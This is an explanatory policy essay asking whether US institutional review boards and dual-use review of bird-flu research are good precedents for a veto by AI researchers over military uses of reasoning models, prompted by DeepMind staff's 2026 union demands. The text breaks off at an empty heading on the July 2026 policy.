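# Research Review Boards as Precedents for a Researcher Veto over Military Uses of AI Reasoning Models

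## What the review boards do and what AI researchers are asking for

In the United States, committees review much biomedical research before it begins, and some can stop it. The best known is the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts and may later suspend or end its approval. A separate process, dual-use review, covers research whose results other people could use to cause harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, mainly because of the military use of their AI models. Whether the biomedical bodies are a good precedent for giving AI researchers such a power depends on what those bodies can stop and how well they have worked when a defence department wanted the research done.

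### The people studied and everyone else

The US law on IRBs followed a scandal over a syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began recording the course of syphilis in a study of 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers did not collect informed consent and told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but nobody offered it to the men. The study ended in 1972, after a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, exposed it and the Associated Press ran the story. Congress passed the *National Research Act* in 1974, which Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, call a direct response to Tuskegee. The Act required institutions applying to the health department for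 money to study human subjects to show that they had set up an IRB to protect the subjects' rights.

Many research institutions already had such boards before the Act. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* records that the health department issued its own regulations on 30 May 1974, six weeks before President Nixon signed the Act. Alexander Capron, in a comment on Rothstein and Wolf's essay, describes the department as scrambling to show Congress that no legislation was necessary. Capron also corrects the essay's description of the Act's scope. The Act covered only research that the health department conducted or funded, as its wording confirms, and not all federal research, as the essay has it. The defence department's own research was therefore outside the Act. Other agencies had their own rules until 1991, when 16 departments and agencies, by the count in CDC's *Effects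 on Research*, adopted a shared regulation on human-subjects research, the Common Rule. The defence department was among them. By 2023 the country had about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities and health care institutions.

An IRB's job is to protect the people in a study. Under the Common Rule, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Ethics review does not have to be limited in this way. Rothstein and Wolf cite a study of 22 countries in which only the United States forbade its review bodies to consider the implications of research for society. American IRBs can still consider some people outside the study. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the health secretary's advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that IRBs also try to reduce risks to living people whom a study exposes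 to harm without enrolling them, such as the household of someone who has taken an experimental live vaccine. Those risks come from carrying out the study, not from what others might later do with the findings.

Dual-use review considers the risks research poses to people other than its subjects. The current US debate goes back to 2011 and 2012, when studies of how the bird flu virus H5N1 might spread through the air caused alarm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for the studies. Estimates put the fatality rate of H5N1 in people at about 60%. Critics feared that a modified virus could escape from a laboratory, and that publishing the results could itself be a security risk. The studies had no human subjects for an IRB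 to protect, but anyone who could catch such a virus if it escaped was at risk.

US policy from 2012 used the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for life sciences research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The committee that assesses this risk inside a research institution is an institutional review entity (IRE), which is different from an IRB, though one university may well have both. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, replaced the earlier policies in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for some categories of research and allows funding for certain other work only after an independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has reviewed and recommended it. The review is meant to ensure that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. "Gain of function" means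 a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

Someone who objects to a military use of an AI model is objecting to how finished work is applied, which the Common Rule requires IRBs to disregard. Dual-use review looks like a closer fit, but it guards against accidents and misuse by hostile actors, and a defence department does not regard its own use of a model as misuse.

### What the DeepMind staff asked for

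The products at issue are reasoning models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers have trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. If asked how to move supplies around a closed port, a reasoning model might list the other routes, calculate the time and fuel for each, and correct an error in its arithmetic before giving an answer. Developers and customers often run these models as agents, which means the models also search files, write and run programs, and use the results to choose their next step.

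Armed forces want reasoning models for much the same reasons that companies do. Military staffs read reports, compare plans, write software and look for weaknesses in computer networks, and one general model can help with all of these. Many earlier military AI systems did a single job, such as picking out vehicles in aerial images. Armed forces also value the models' speed, but that speed causes worry too. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, was concerned that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions that can kill people within seconds.

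Around the end of April 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven AI companies, including Google, had agreed to let their systems run on its classified networks, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini models there for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). On 5 May, DeepMind staff in London asked management to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, and to restore a pledge, removed from its website in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also made two requests that bear on review boards: an independent ethics oversight body, and what the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI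 Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal". Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, and in November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

An ethics body would judge projects, whereas a right of refusal would let an individual engineer decline to work on them. The union's statement does not specify whether the body could stop a project or only comment on it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage through a seat in ethics review, in deployment decisions, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A seat alone would give its holder a voice, and perhaps a vote, but not a veto.

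### What "veto" can mean

People use the word "veto" loosely for three powers that have quite different effects.

A binding veto is a refusal that no manager, funder or customer may lawfully override for the same project. IRBs have something close to this over federal health grants. Under *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the health secretary may not approve or fund a project that requires IRB review unless a majority of the board has recommended it. This holds even if the secretary thinks the board is mistaken. But the provision governs only the grant, and the Common Rule covers only research that the federal government conducts or funds.

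In an advisory review, the decision-maker may set aside a negative finding. The review of the Tuskegee study is an example. After the press report, the assistant secretary responsible for health appointed a panel to look into the study. The panel found it "ethically unjustified" and in October 1972 advised stopping it. The assistant secretary, who was free to reject that advice, announced the study's end a month later. Congress gave advice more weight in the 1974 Act, which set up a temporary national commission on research ethics. The health secretary had to publish the commission's recommendations, take comments, and decide within 180 days whether to act on them. The secretary could still decide against them, but had to publish the reasons.

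Individual refusal is one person's right not to work on a project, which can continue with others. The 1974 Act also includes this right, two sections after the one on IRBs. Nobody had to perform or assist in any part of a research activity funded by the health department if it went against their religious beliefs or moral convictions. An institution with a health department research grant could not dismiss a doctor or other health worker, or pass them over for promotion, for refusing on those grounds. The same clause protected staff who had chosen to take part in lawful research. A hospital can therefore find another nurse if one refuses to assist in a trial, but the health department cannot fund the trial if the hospital's IRB votes against it.

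The DeepMind staff have explicitly asked for an individual right to refuse military work. A binding veto would be a much larger concession. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left over current military contracts, but someone who has to resign to avoid the work does not have a right to refuse it.

Enough refusals at once can stop a project in practice. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. The employees had no authority to cancel it, but their protest made it too damaging for Google to keep. Current and former employees have told Nolan that this leverage has since weakened as the industry has cut jobs. Its dependence on the labour market is one reason to want a formal power instead.

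### Sponsors and defence customers

Pressure on a review body can come from the sponsor, who pays for the research and wants it completed, or from whoever wants to use the result. When the NIH funds a drug trial at a university, the NIH is the sponsor. The university's IRB sits inside an institution that wants the grant, and Rothstein and Wolf point out that its members may feel pressure to approve.

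A defence customer is a military or intelligence body that wants to use the product, whether or not it paid for the research. For example, the Pentagon is a defence customer for Gemini, which Google developed as a general product, because it wants to run Gemini on classified networks. The defence department can also be both funder and customer if it funds a project and then uses the result.

Sponsors and defence customers put different kinds of pressure on a reviewer. A sponsor's main leverage is money, since a board that turns down a sponsor's project costs its institution a grant. A defence customer may arrive after the research is over, when there is no longer a study to stop. It is also part of a government, which can apply pressure that an ordinary buyer cannot. Nolan reports that when Anthropic, another AI company, refused a similar deal, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence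 contractors to stop using its products. Congress seems to have had sponsors in mind in 1974. At any rate, the condition it placed on grant applications works only on institutions that want a grant. Good behaviour by IRBs toward paying sponsors is therefore weak evidence about how a similar board would fare against the Pentagon.

Review bodies differ in ways that their names tend to hide, and four questions bring out most of the differences:

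1. What must come before the body?
2. On what grounds may it refuse?
3. Who can overrule it?
4. Who appoints and pays it?

Which projects a review body must see is easy to overlook, but even a body with strong powers can do little if the people who run a project may decide for themselves that it falls outside the body's remit. The grounds for refusal also matter, because a body that may consider only the welfare of research subjects cannot refuse a project over what an army will do with it. If someone can overrule the body, its review is advisory rather than a binding veto. How members are appointed and paid affects whether they will use the power they have.

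In 1974, Congress required institutions applying for health department money for research on human subjects to set up an IRB to review that research and protect the subjects' rights. The section of the Act that created IRBs contains nothing on who could overrule one. The Act also provided for a permanent council to advise the health secretary on protecting research subjects. The secretary was to appoint its members and chair it.

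The DeepMind request, as the union published it, is for an "independent" ethics body, which suggests that Google's management should not control it. The request does not specify who would choose or pay the body's members, which projects it would review, what would count as a reason to refuse one, or whether Google could go ahead despite a refusal.

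## How an institutional review board can stop a study

The 1974 Act required IRBs but did not specify who could overrule them. The health department, HHS, specified most of this in its January 1981 regulations, and much of their wording remains in the current Common Rule, which took effect in 2018. Each department that adopted the rule has its own copy with matching section numbers, so section 46.109 of the health department's copy corresponds to section 219.109 of the defence department's.

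### Who sits on the board and how it votes

Section 46.107 of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to have at least five members. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific areas and at least one with nonscientific areas. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative who has one. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. This rule covers a member's own stake in the study but not the institution's stake in the grant. The board may invite outside experts to advise it, but they cannot vote.

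Under Section 46.109, the board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or disapprove it. A majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, must attend the meeting. Approval requires a majority of those present, so a tied vote blocks the study. During the drafting of the 1981 rule, some commenters worried that a lone nonscientist could veto research by not attending. HHS (1981) replied that it did not expect this, and that a board with more than one nonscientist would not have the problem.

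For some low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member can review the proposal without a meeting. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it. A board that disapproves a study must give the investigator its reasons in writing and a chance to respond.

Section 46.111 lists what the board must find before it approves a study. The study must minimise risks to subjects, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The selection of subjects must be equitable. The investigator must obtain and document informed consent, unless the board waives this on grounds the rule specifies. Where relevant, the plan must also provide for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy, and subjects vulnerable to pressure need additional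 safeguards. A study must meet every criterion, so the board can refuse it for failing one.

An earlier draft of the HHS rules would also have required boards to judge whether a study's methods suited its objectives. Many commenters objected that boards lacked the expertise, and some worried that the requirement would threaten academic freedom. HHS dropped it and left the question to scientific peer review.

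### An invented study, from submission to suspension

Suppose a sleep researcher at a university hospital wins an NIH grant to test a new stimulant. She plans to keep 60 healthy volunteers awake for 40 hours, give half the drug and half a placebo, and test their attention. She would recruit junior doctors from her own department and send everyone home when the tests end.

The hospital's IRB has nine members. One is working on the study, so he answers a few questions and leaves before the vote. Six others are present, including a retired schoolteacher, and four of them vote against the study. The board writes to the researcher that junior doctors may find it hard to refuse someone who writes their references, that a person who has been awake for 40 hours should not drive home, and that the consent form does not mention that similar drugs have disturbed people's heart rhythms. The researcher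 comes to the next meeting and argues that junior doctors are used to losing sleep, but the board does not change its mind. The dean of the medical school wants the grant but cannot let the study start without the board's approval.

She then rewrites the consent form and submits a revised plan. She will recruit through public advertisements, keep the volunteers in the hospital until they have slept, and monitor their hearts. The board approves the plan five to one and asks for a progress report every six months. The rule requires at least one review a year for a study of this kind. The university certifies the approval to the NIH, and the researcher can begin.

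Seven months later, two volunteers have seizures, which nothing in the earlier data on the drug had suggested. Section 46.113 allows a board to suspend or terminate its approval if the investigator is not following the board's requirements or if the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". The seizures clearly meet the second condition. That wording was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*.

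The rule does not specify who acts first in an emergency, so institutions have their own procedures. Michigan State University's *Termination or Suspension of IRB Approval*, for example, allows the chair or vice-chair to suspend a study at once, and the full board later decides whether to continue the suspension. A suspension can cover part of a study, such as enrolment, and the board can lift it. A termination is permanent, and only the full board can order one.

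If the invented hospital has similar rules, its chair could stop all further doses on the day of the second seizure while doctors kept checking on the volunteers who had already taken the drug. The board would have to promptly report the suspension and its reasons to the researcher, hospital officials and the agency paying for the study. The board might let the study resume if a mistake in preparing the doses had caused the seizures, but it would probably terminate its approval if the drug itself had caused them.

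### Who can overrule a refusal

Under section 46.112, an institution's officials, including the dean in this story, may reject research that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. Michigan State explicitly applies the bar on approval after a suspension or termination too. HHS added the provision in 1981 because commenters noticed that nothing in the draft prevented an institution from overruling its board. HHS explained that an institution need not conduct research it does not choose to conduct, so management keeps its own veto.

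In the same response, however, HHS stated that an institution may set up procedures for appealing an IRB's decision to another IRB. The dean therefore cannot override a board's refusal, but a second board could still approve the study.

Studies at more than one US institution usually have a single IRB for all the sites, so a refusal by that board stops the study at every US site. The federal agency that supports the study either chooses the board or accepts the one that the lead institution proposes.

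Section 46.101 also lets the head of a federal department make the final judgment on whether the rule covers a particular activity, and waive some or all of the rule for a study or a class of studies. Both decisions must be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report, the national commission's 1979 statement of research ethics. The department must normally publish a notice justifying a waiver. Either power can remove a study from an IRB's authority, though neither reverses the board's vote. The department head may delegate both powers to other officials. For research that the Pentagon conducts or funds, Pentagon officials hold these powers.

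Under the definition of a binding veto, an IRB's refusal fully binds managers, but it binds funders only as long as the department concerned accepts that the rule applies.

### What makes an institution obey

An institution obeys its IRB mainly because it has promised to in return for federal money. Under section 46.103, any institution that conducts federally supported research covered by the rule must give the government a written assurance that it will comply. It must also certify that an IRB has approved each study that needs review, and the research may not start until the funding agency receives the certification. Section 46.122 bars agencies from spending federal money on human-subjects research that has not met the rule's requirements.

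An institution that let the sleep study go ahead anyway would risk more than one grant, which is a serious threat to a university that depends on federal money. If an institution materially fails to comply, a department head may suspend or end support for any of its projects. The department may also hold the failure against the institution, or the scientist who led the work, in later applications. In judging those applications, it may count a failure to protect subjects in research that no federal regulation covered.

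Drug companies often pay for trials themselves, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays. The procedure is much the same. An FDA-regulated trial needs the votes of a majority of the members present, according to the eCFR text, and eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* likewise bars officials from approving a study the board has not approved. The FDA can enforce these rules because a company needs its permission to test an unapproved drug on people and again to sell it, and the agency may disregard data from a trial that no IRB approved.

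The invented sleep study would have to satisfy both sets of rules because it has an NIH grant and uses an unapproved drug. In 2016, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to reconcile the two sets as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule for this in September 2022 but had not finalized it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). One remaining difference is that the FDA does not yet require a single IRB for studies at several sites. In June 2026, HHS announced that the FDA would continue work on such a requirement as part of a programme to speed up clinical trials, described in Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026).

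### How often boards refuse

Review boards seem to refuse few studies outright, although the evidence is old and there appears to be no recent national figure. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises the main surveys up to 2003.

The largest early study, by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, covered reviews at 61 institutions in 1974 and 1975. Boards required changes or more information in half of the projects and approved 44% as submitted, with no data for the other 6%. About 14% of the boards modified every study they reviewed, while 22% modified no more than a third. Most of the changes concerned consent forms and procedures, and they may have done little good, since the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals.

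Chlebowski's study, published in 1984, looked at a year of decisions by one teaching hospital's board. Of 168 new protocols, the board approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with comments. It deferred the remaining 13 and disapproved none. Investigators resubmitted nine of the 13, which the board approved, and dropped the other four. Cleary's 1987 survey of political science departments found that boards had cleared 159 protocols unchanged and 22 after changes, and had denied none. The lack of denials is not surprising, because political science research is mostly low-risk. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a study for the NIH that also found few outright rejections, though boards approved fewer than 20% of proposals as submitted.

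Boards might refuse so few studies because they are lenient, or because investigators know what a board will refuse and plan around it. A study that Goldman and Katz published in 1982 provides some evidence of leniency. They sent the same three protocols to 32 university boards, 22 of which took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards disagreed with one another, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. One board's chair replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job. But the four protocols that investigators dropped at Chlebowski's hospital were in effect refused, and a count of disapprovals does not include them.

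Judging by these figures, an IRB mostly uses its veto power to negotiate changes to studies. Investigators accept the changes because the board could refuse approval, and most of the changes concern how a study treats its subjects.

### Later uses do not count

Suppose the sleep study had gone well and the air force had taken an interest in the drug. A board member might think it wrong to give pilots a stimulant so they can fly longer bombing missions, but that objection would not have been a reason to refuse the study. The air force's interest would not have been a reason to suspend it either, because that interest would not have breached the board's conditions or harmed a volunteer.

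Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, on weighing risks against benefits, excludes the long-range effects of research. The national commission had recommended this exclusion in 1978. In the consultation that followed, a few commenters found it unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few others supported it. Without explaining why, HHS kept it and advised boards to consider only what might result from conducting the research. One plausible reason is that a hospital committee has no special ability to forecast the effects of research on society, and could use such forecasts to block studies whose conclusions it disliked.

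Boards have no strong argument for getting around the provision, and they seem unlikely to try. A board could argue that the exclusion is only guidance, because it uses the word "should", whereas the duty to apply the approval criteria is a "shall". It could also argue that a use planned for next month is not a long-range effect, unlike the provision's one example, effects on public policy. But the criterion concerns risks to subjects, and the people affected by a later use are usually not subjects. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) predicted that most IRBs would read the provision as a prohibition, even where an AI system might harm whole groups of people through profiling or bias.

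The exclusion also applies only to harms. A board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, including the good it will do for people outside the study, but may not count the harm it will do to them. SACHRP pointed out this asymmetry and observed that it favors AI research, because the most important harms of such research fall on groups rather than individual subjects.

Elisa Hurley, then the head of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics review, made a similar point in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. She argued that the people whose data train an algorithm usually face little risk, and that the serious risk is to the people it is later used on. One of her examples was an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to decide which patients needed more intensive care. Its designers had used past spending on a patient as a measure of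 medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, the algorithm underestimated their needs, and they received worse care than other patients. An IRB reviewing the development of such a tool could not have counted that harm as a risk of the research.

SACHRP recommended guidance to ensure that HHS considers benefits and harms to affected groups when it decides which AI projects to fund. It did not ask for IRBs to have wider grounds for stopping a study. Having the funder weigh these effects may work for health research, but it would be of little use for a military project, where the funder wants the use that others object to.

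### A targeting aid tested on willing soldiers

A harder case shows how much the exclusion matters. Suppose the Pentagon pays a university to test an AI aid that marks possible targets in aerial images. Forty soldiers in a laboratory classify vehicles and people in recorded footage, half the time with the aid's suggestions and half without. The investigators want to know whether soldiers work faster with the aid and whether they notice its mistakes. The soldiers know what the aid is for, and all have freely agreed to take part.

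A soldier may feel unable to refuse if a commanding officer is in the room during recruitment, so an IRB can require the officer to stay away. A poor score could damage a soldier's career, so the board can require the investigators to keep individual results from the chain of command. It can also insist that the consent form state the study's purpose plainly, so that a soldier who objects to such weapons can decline. If the investigators accept these conditions, the remaining risks are tiredness and perhaps some distress at the footage.

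Suppose the study finds that soldiers accept the aid's suggestions even when it has marked a civilian vehicle as military. If the army deployed the aid, people could die. That is far more serious than anything that could happen to the 40 soldiers, but the board should not count it as a risk because it would come from applying the study's findings. The board may count the finding as a benefit, because it is important to know that soldiers miss these errors. Even a board member who thinks the aid has no value would struggle to refuse the study on the ratio of risk to benefit, because the risk to the soldiers is so small that little benefit is needed to justify it.

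The rule defines a human subject as a living person whom an investigator obtains information about by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Someone filmed from the air while driving on a public road probably meets neither condition. Even if some of the people in the footage did count as subjects, the board would protect them from what the study did with their images, not from a later air strike.

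The study might not need full review. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless and painless tasks, such as online games and puzzles, with adults who have agreed to them in advance. The exemption applies if, for instance, the investigators record the answers without identifying anyone. Sorting images on a screen could well qualify, provided the investigators had no reason to think the soldiers would find it offensive or embarrassing.

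The university's managers, by contrast, could refuse the study because of the military use. Section 46.112 lets officials reject research that the IRB has approved, and it does not limit their reasons. However, the managers who hold this power also stand to gain from the contract.

### Research that no board has to see

An IRB can stop only studies that are submitted to it for review. The Common Rule requires review of human-subjects research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates under the rule. FDA regulations impose a parallel requirement on studies of products the agency regulates. A privately funded study on human subjects that involves no FDA-regulated product falls under neither requirement.

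In 1979 HHS proposed a much wider rule, which would have required any institution receiving HHS money for human-subjects research to submit all its other human-subjects research to an IRB too, whoever paid for it. Most of the nearly 100 commenters who addressed the idea opposed it. Some argued that requiring prior review of research without federal funds would violate the First Amendment, and several federal agencies warned that the rule might conflict with their own missions. HHS abandoned the proposal after its lawyers found no clear basis for it in the 1974 Act. Many universities send all their human-subjects research to an IRB anyway, under their own policies.

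Facebook's study of emotions is the best-known example of the gap. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to take part. The paper relied on their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy, given when they opened their accounts, as consent.

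The users seem to fit the definition of human subjects, which covers people whose surroundings an investigator manipulates for research. But Facebook was a private company using its own money, and it was not testing a drug or medical device. Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, which did have an IRB. The board did not review the study because it concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research, since Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results and no identifiable data about individuals. However, the paper credits both Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the study. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out, but acknowledged that Facebook had been under no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

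Cornell first announced that the Army Research Office had helped fund the study, but later corrected this to say that the study had received no outside funding. If the army had paid for the experiment, the Common Rule would have covered it, and the users would have had a claim to a review, a claim they did not have when Facebook paid.

States can close the gap because the Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in place. Since 2002, Maryland has required all human-subjects research in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. But Maryland's law applies only to research on human subjects, and a company that trains a reasoning model on text and then licenses it to the Pentagon may never do any. If the Pentagon later uses the model in an authorised operation, that use would not count as research, because a clause added in 2018 excludes authorised defence activities from the definition.

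## How dual-use reviewers weigh what others may do with the results

Dual-use review is the only kind of biomedical review in the United States that judges later misuse. Reviewers ask who could use a result to cause harm, how easily and how soon, and whether the benefits of the research are worth that risk. They can therefore object on grounds that an institutional review board (IRB) must ignore. But the national bodies that have done these reviews have mostly acted as advisers, and in the best-known case the reviewers reversed their advice within four months.

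### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on the H5N1 bird flu virus to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Their teams had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people because the two have similar airways. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals. The papers showed that it could and also described how to produce such a virus.

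The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. The board is a federal advisory committee with up to 25 voting members, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It takes up questions at the government's request, and its members come from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and national security.

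In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Members later wrote in *Science* that the recommendation was unanimous and the first of its kind in the life sciences. They feared that a person, an organisation or a government could use the details to build a similar virus. HHS agreed with the board and passed its "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors, according to an NIH statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). A month later, the journals had not published either paper.

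On 20 January 2012, the authors and other H5N1 researchers announced a 60-day pause on some of their experiments, including any that made the virus spread more easily among mammals. The NIH and other US agencies promised to observe the pause in their own work. No review body had ordered the researchers to stop, so the pause would last only as long as they chose to keep to it.

Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the missing details, so the board's compromise depended on a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate reason to see them. The government planned such a system, but it did not yet exist. People who discussed the plan over the following months concluded that nobody could set it up quickly, if at all. In practice, that left a choice between publishing the details for everyone and withholding them from everyone.

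The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting in February. They then revised their papers, and HHS reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March. This time the members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term danger, or the risk of misuse is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority of the board thought the revised papers did not meet this standard for restriction, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought publication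 could help people monitoring the virus in birds, who could look for the mutations, and governments deciding which vaccines to stockpile. The majority worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be withholding health information.

The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's data. They thought his modified viruses did spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, which is highly pathogenic in people. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

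The two sides disagreed partly about what the ferret experiments had shown and partly about what a stranger could do with the methods. Flu researchers know the most about both, but many of them do similar work and have an interest in publishing it, so a board that relies on their advice needs to choose its advisers carefully.

### A complaint about the second meeting

One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, then director of the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, thought that officials had chosen the witnesses unfairly. In a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, he argued that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked on 13 April, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it in detail.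 Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher reported the same charge for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

Osterholm complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, and so had a stake in the board's decision. The board had heard from nobody who worked directly on controlling H5N1, although the supposed benefit to that work was a main argument for publication. He also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. It had not covered the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Osterholm thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks, though he did not allege a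 sinister motive. Fouchier had told the meeting that he had already found another mutation that let the virus spread between ferrets, so the board would soon face the same problem with another paper.

Patterson rejected the charge in a letter of 25 April, which CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises. She wrote that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its opinion of the originals. Staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, and she could find no comments on it from Osterholm, nor any suggestions for other experts. She said an official from the US Department of Agriculture and another from the World Health Organization had attended to speak for disease control. Many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

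It is hard to tell from the two letters whether the agenda changed the result. The new data alone could have persuaded people, and Osterholm voted for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. But his complaint does not depend on bad intentions, because the NIH had paid for both studies and its staff planned the meeting at which the board judged them. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, thought his points deserved serious discussion.

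The board's vote was advisory and went to the NIH director and the health secretary for a decision, according to a press statement (NSABB, 2012). The secretary agreed with the board on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Fouchier's also appeared that year.

### Moving the review to an earlier stage

The board itself thought the review came too late. In its March findings, it argued that reviewers should identify dual-use problems early in the research, rather than when a paper is ready for publication. By then the virus exists, several people know how to make it, and a reviewer can only try to limit who else finds out.

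The government's first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), issued on 29 March 2012, required federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in the life sciences research they funded. A second policy, issued in September 2014, required institutions doing federally funded work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins to set up an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that assesses dual-use risk. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, NIH officials would not fund a proposal that the institution's IRE or biosafety committee had not approved. A local committee could therefore keep a project from getting NIH money, much as an IRB can.

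In autumn 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 the White House science office, OSTP, recommended that departments review each project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential before funding it, and HHS adopted a framework for doing so.

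In the seven years to July 2025, the NIH referred only four projects to the department's review group under that framework. The researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by the DURC policies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of those proposals and projects would not have met the framework's narrower definition.

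The review group saw a project only if an agency referred it. At the NIH institute that funds most work on infectious diseases, a committee decided whether a proposal needed department-level review, and the researchers could then modify or remove the work that would have triggered it. Some presumably did, so the framework probably prevented more work than the number of reviewed projects suggests. The NIH may also have failed to refer projects that it should have. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying such proposals, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

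In May 2024, the government published a single policy to replace the earlier ones, effective 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research in the meantime. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the NIH began suspending projects in June. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), put the number of suspended projects at 40, which is ten times as many as the 2017 framework had ever reviewed. It reported that about half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated.

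### What the July 2026 policy requires

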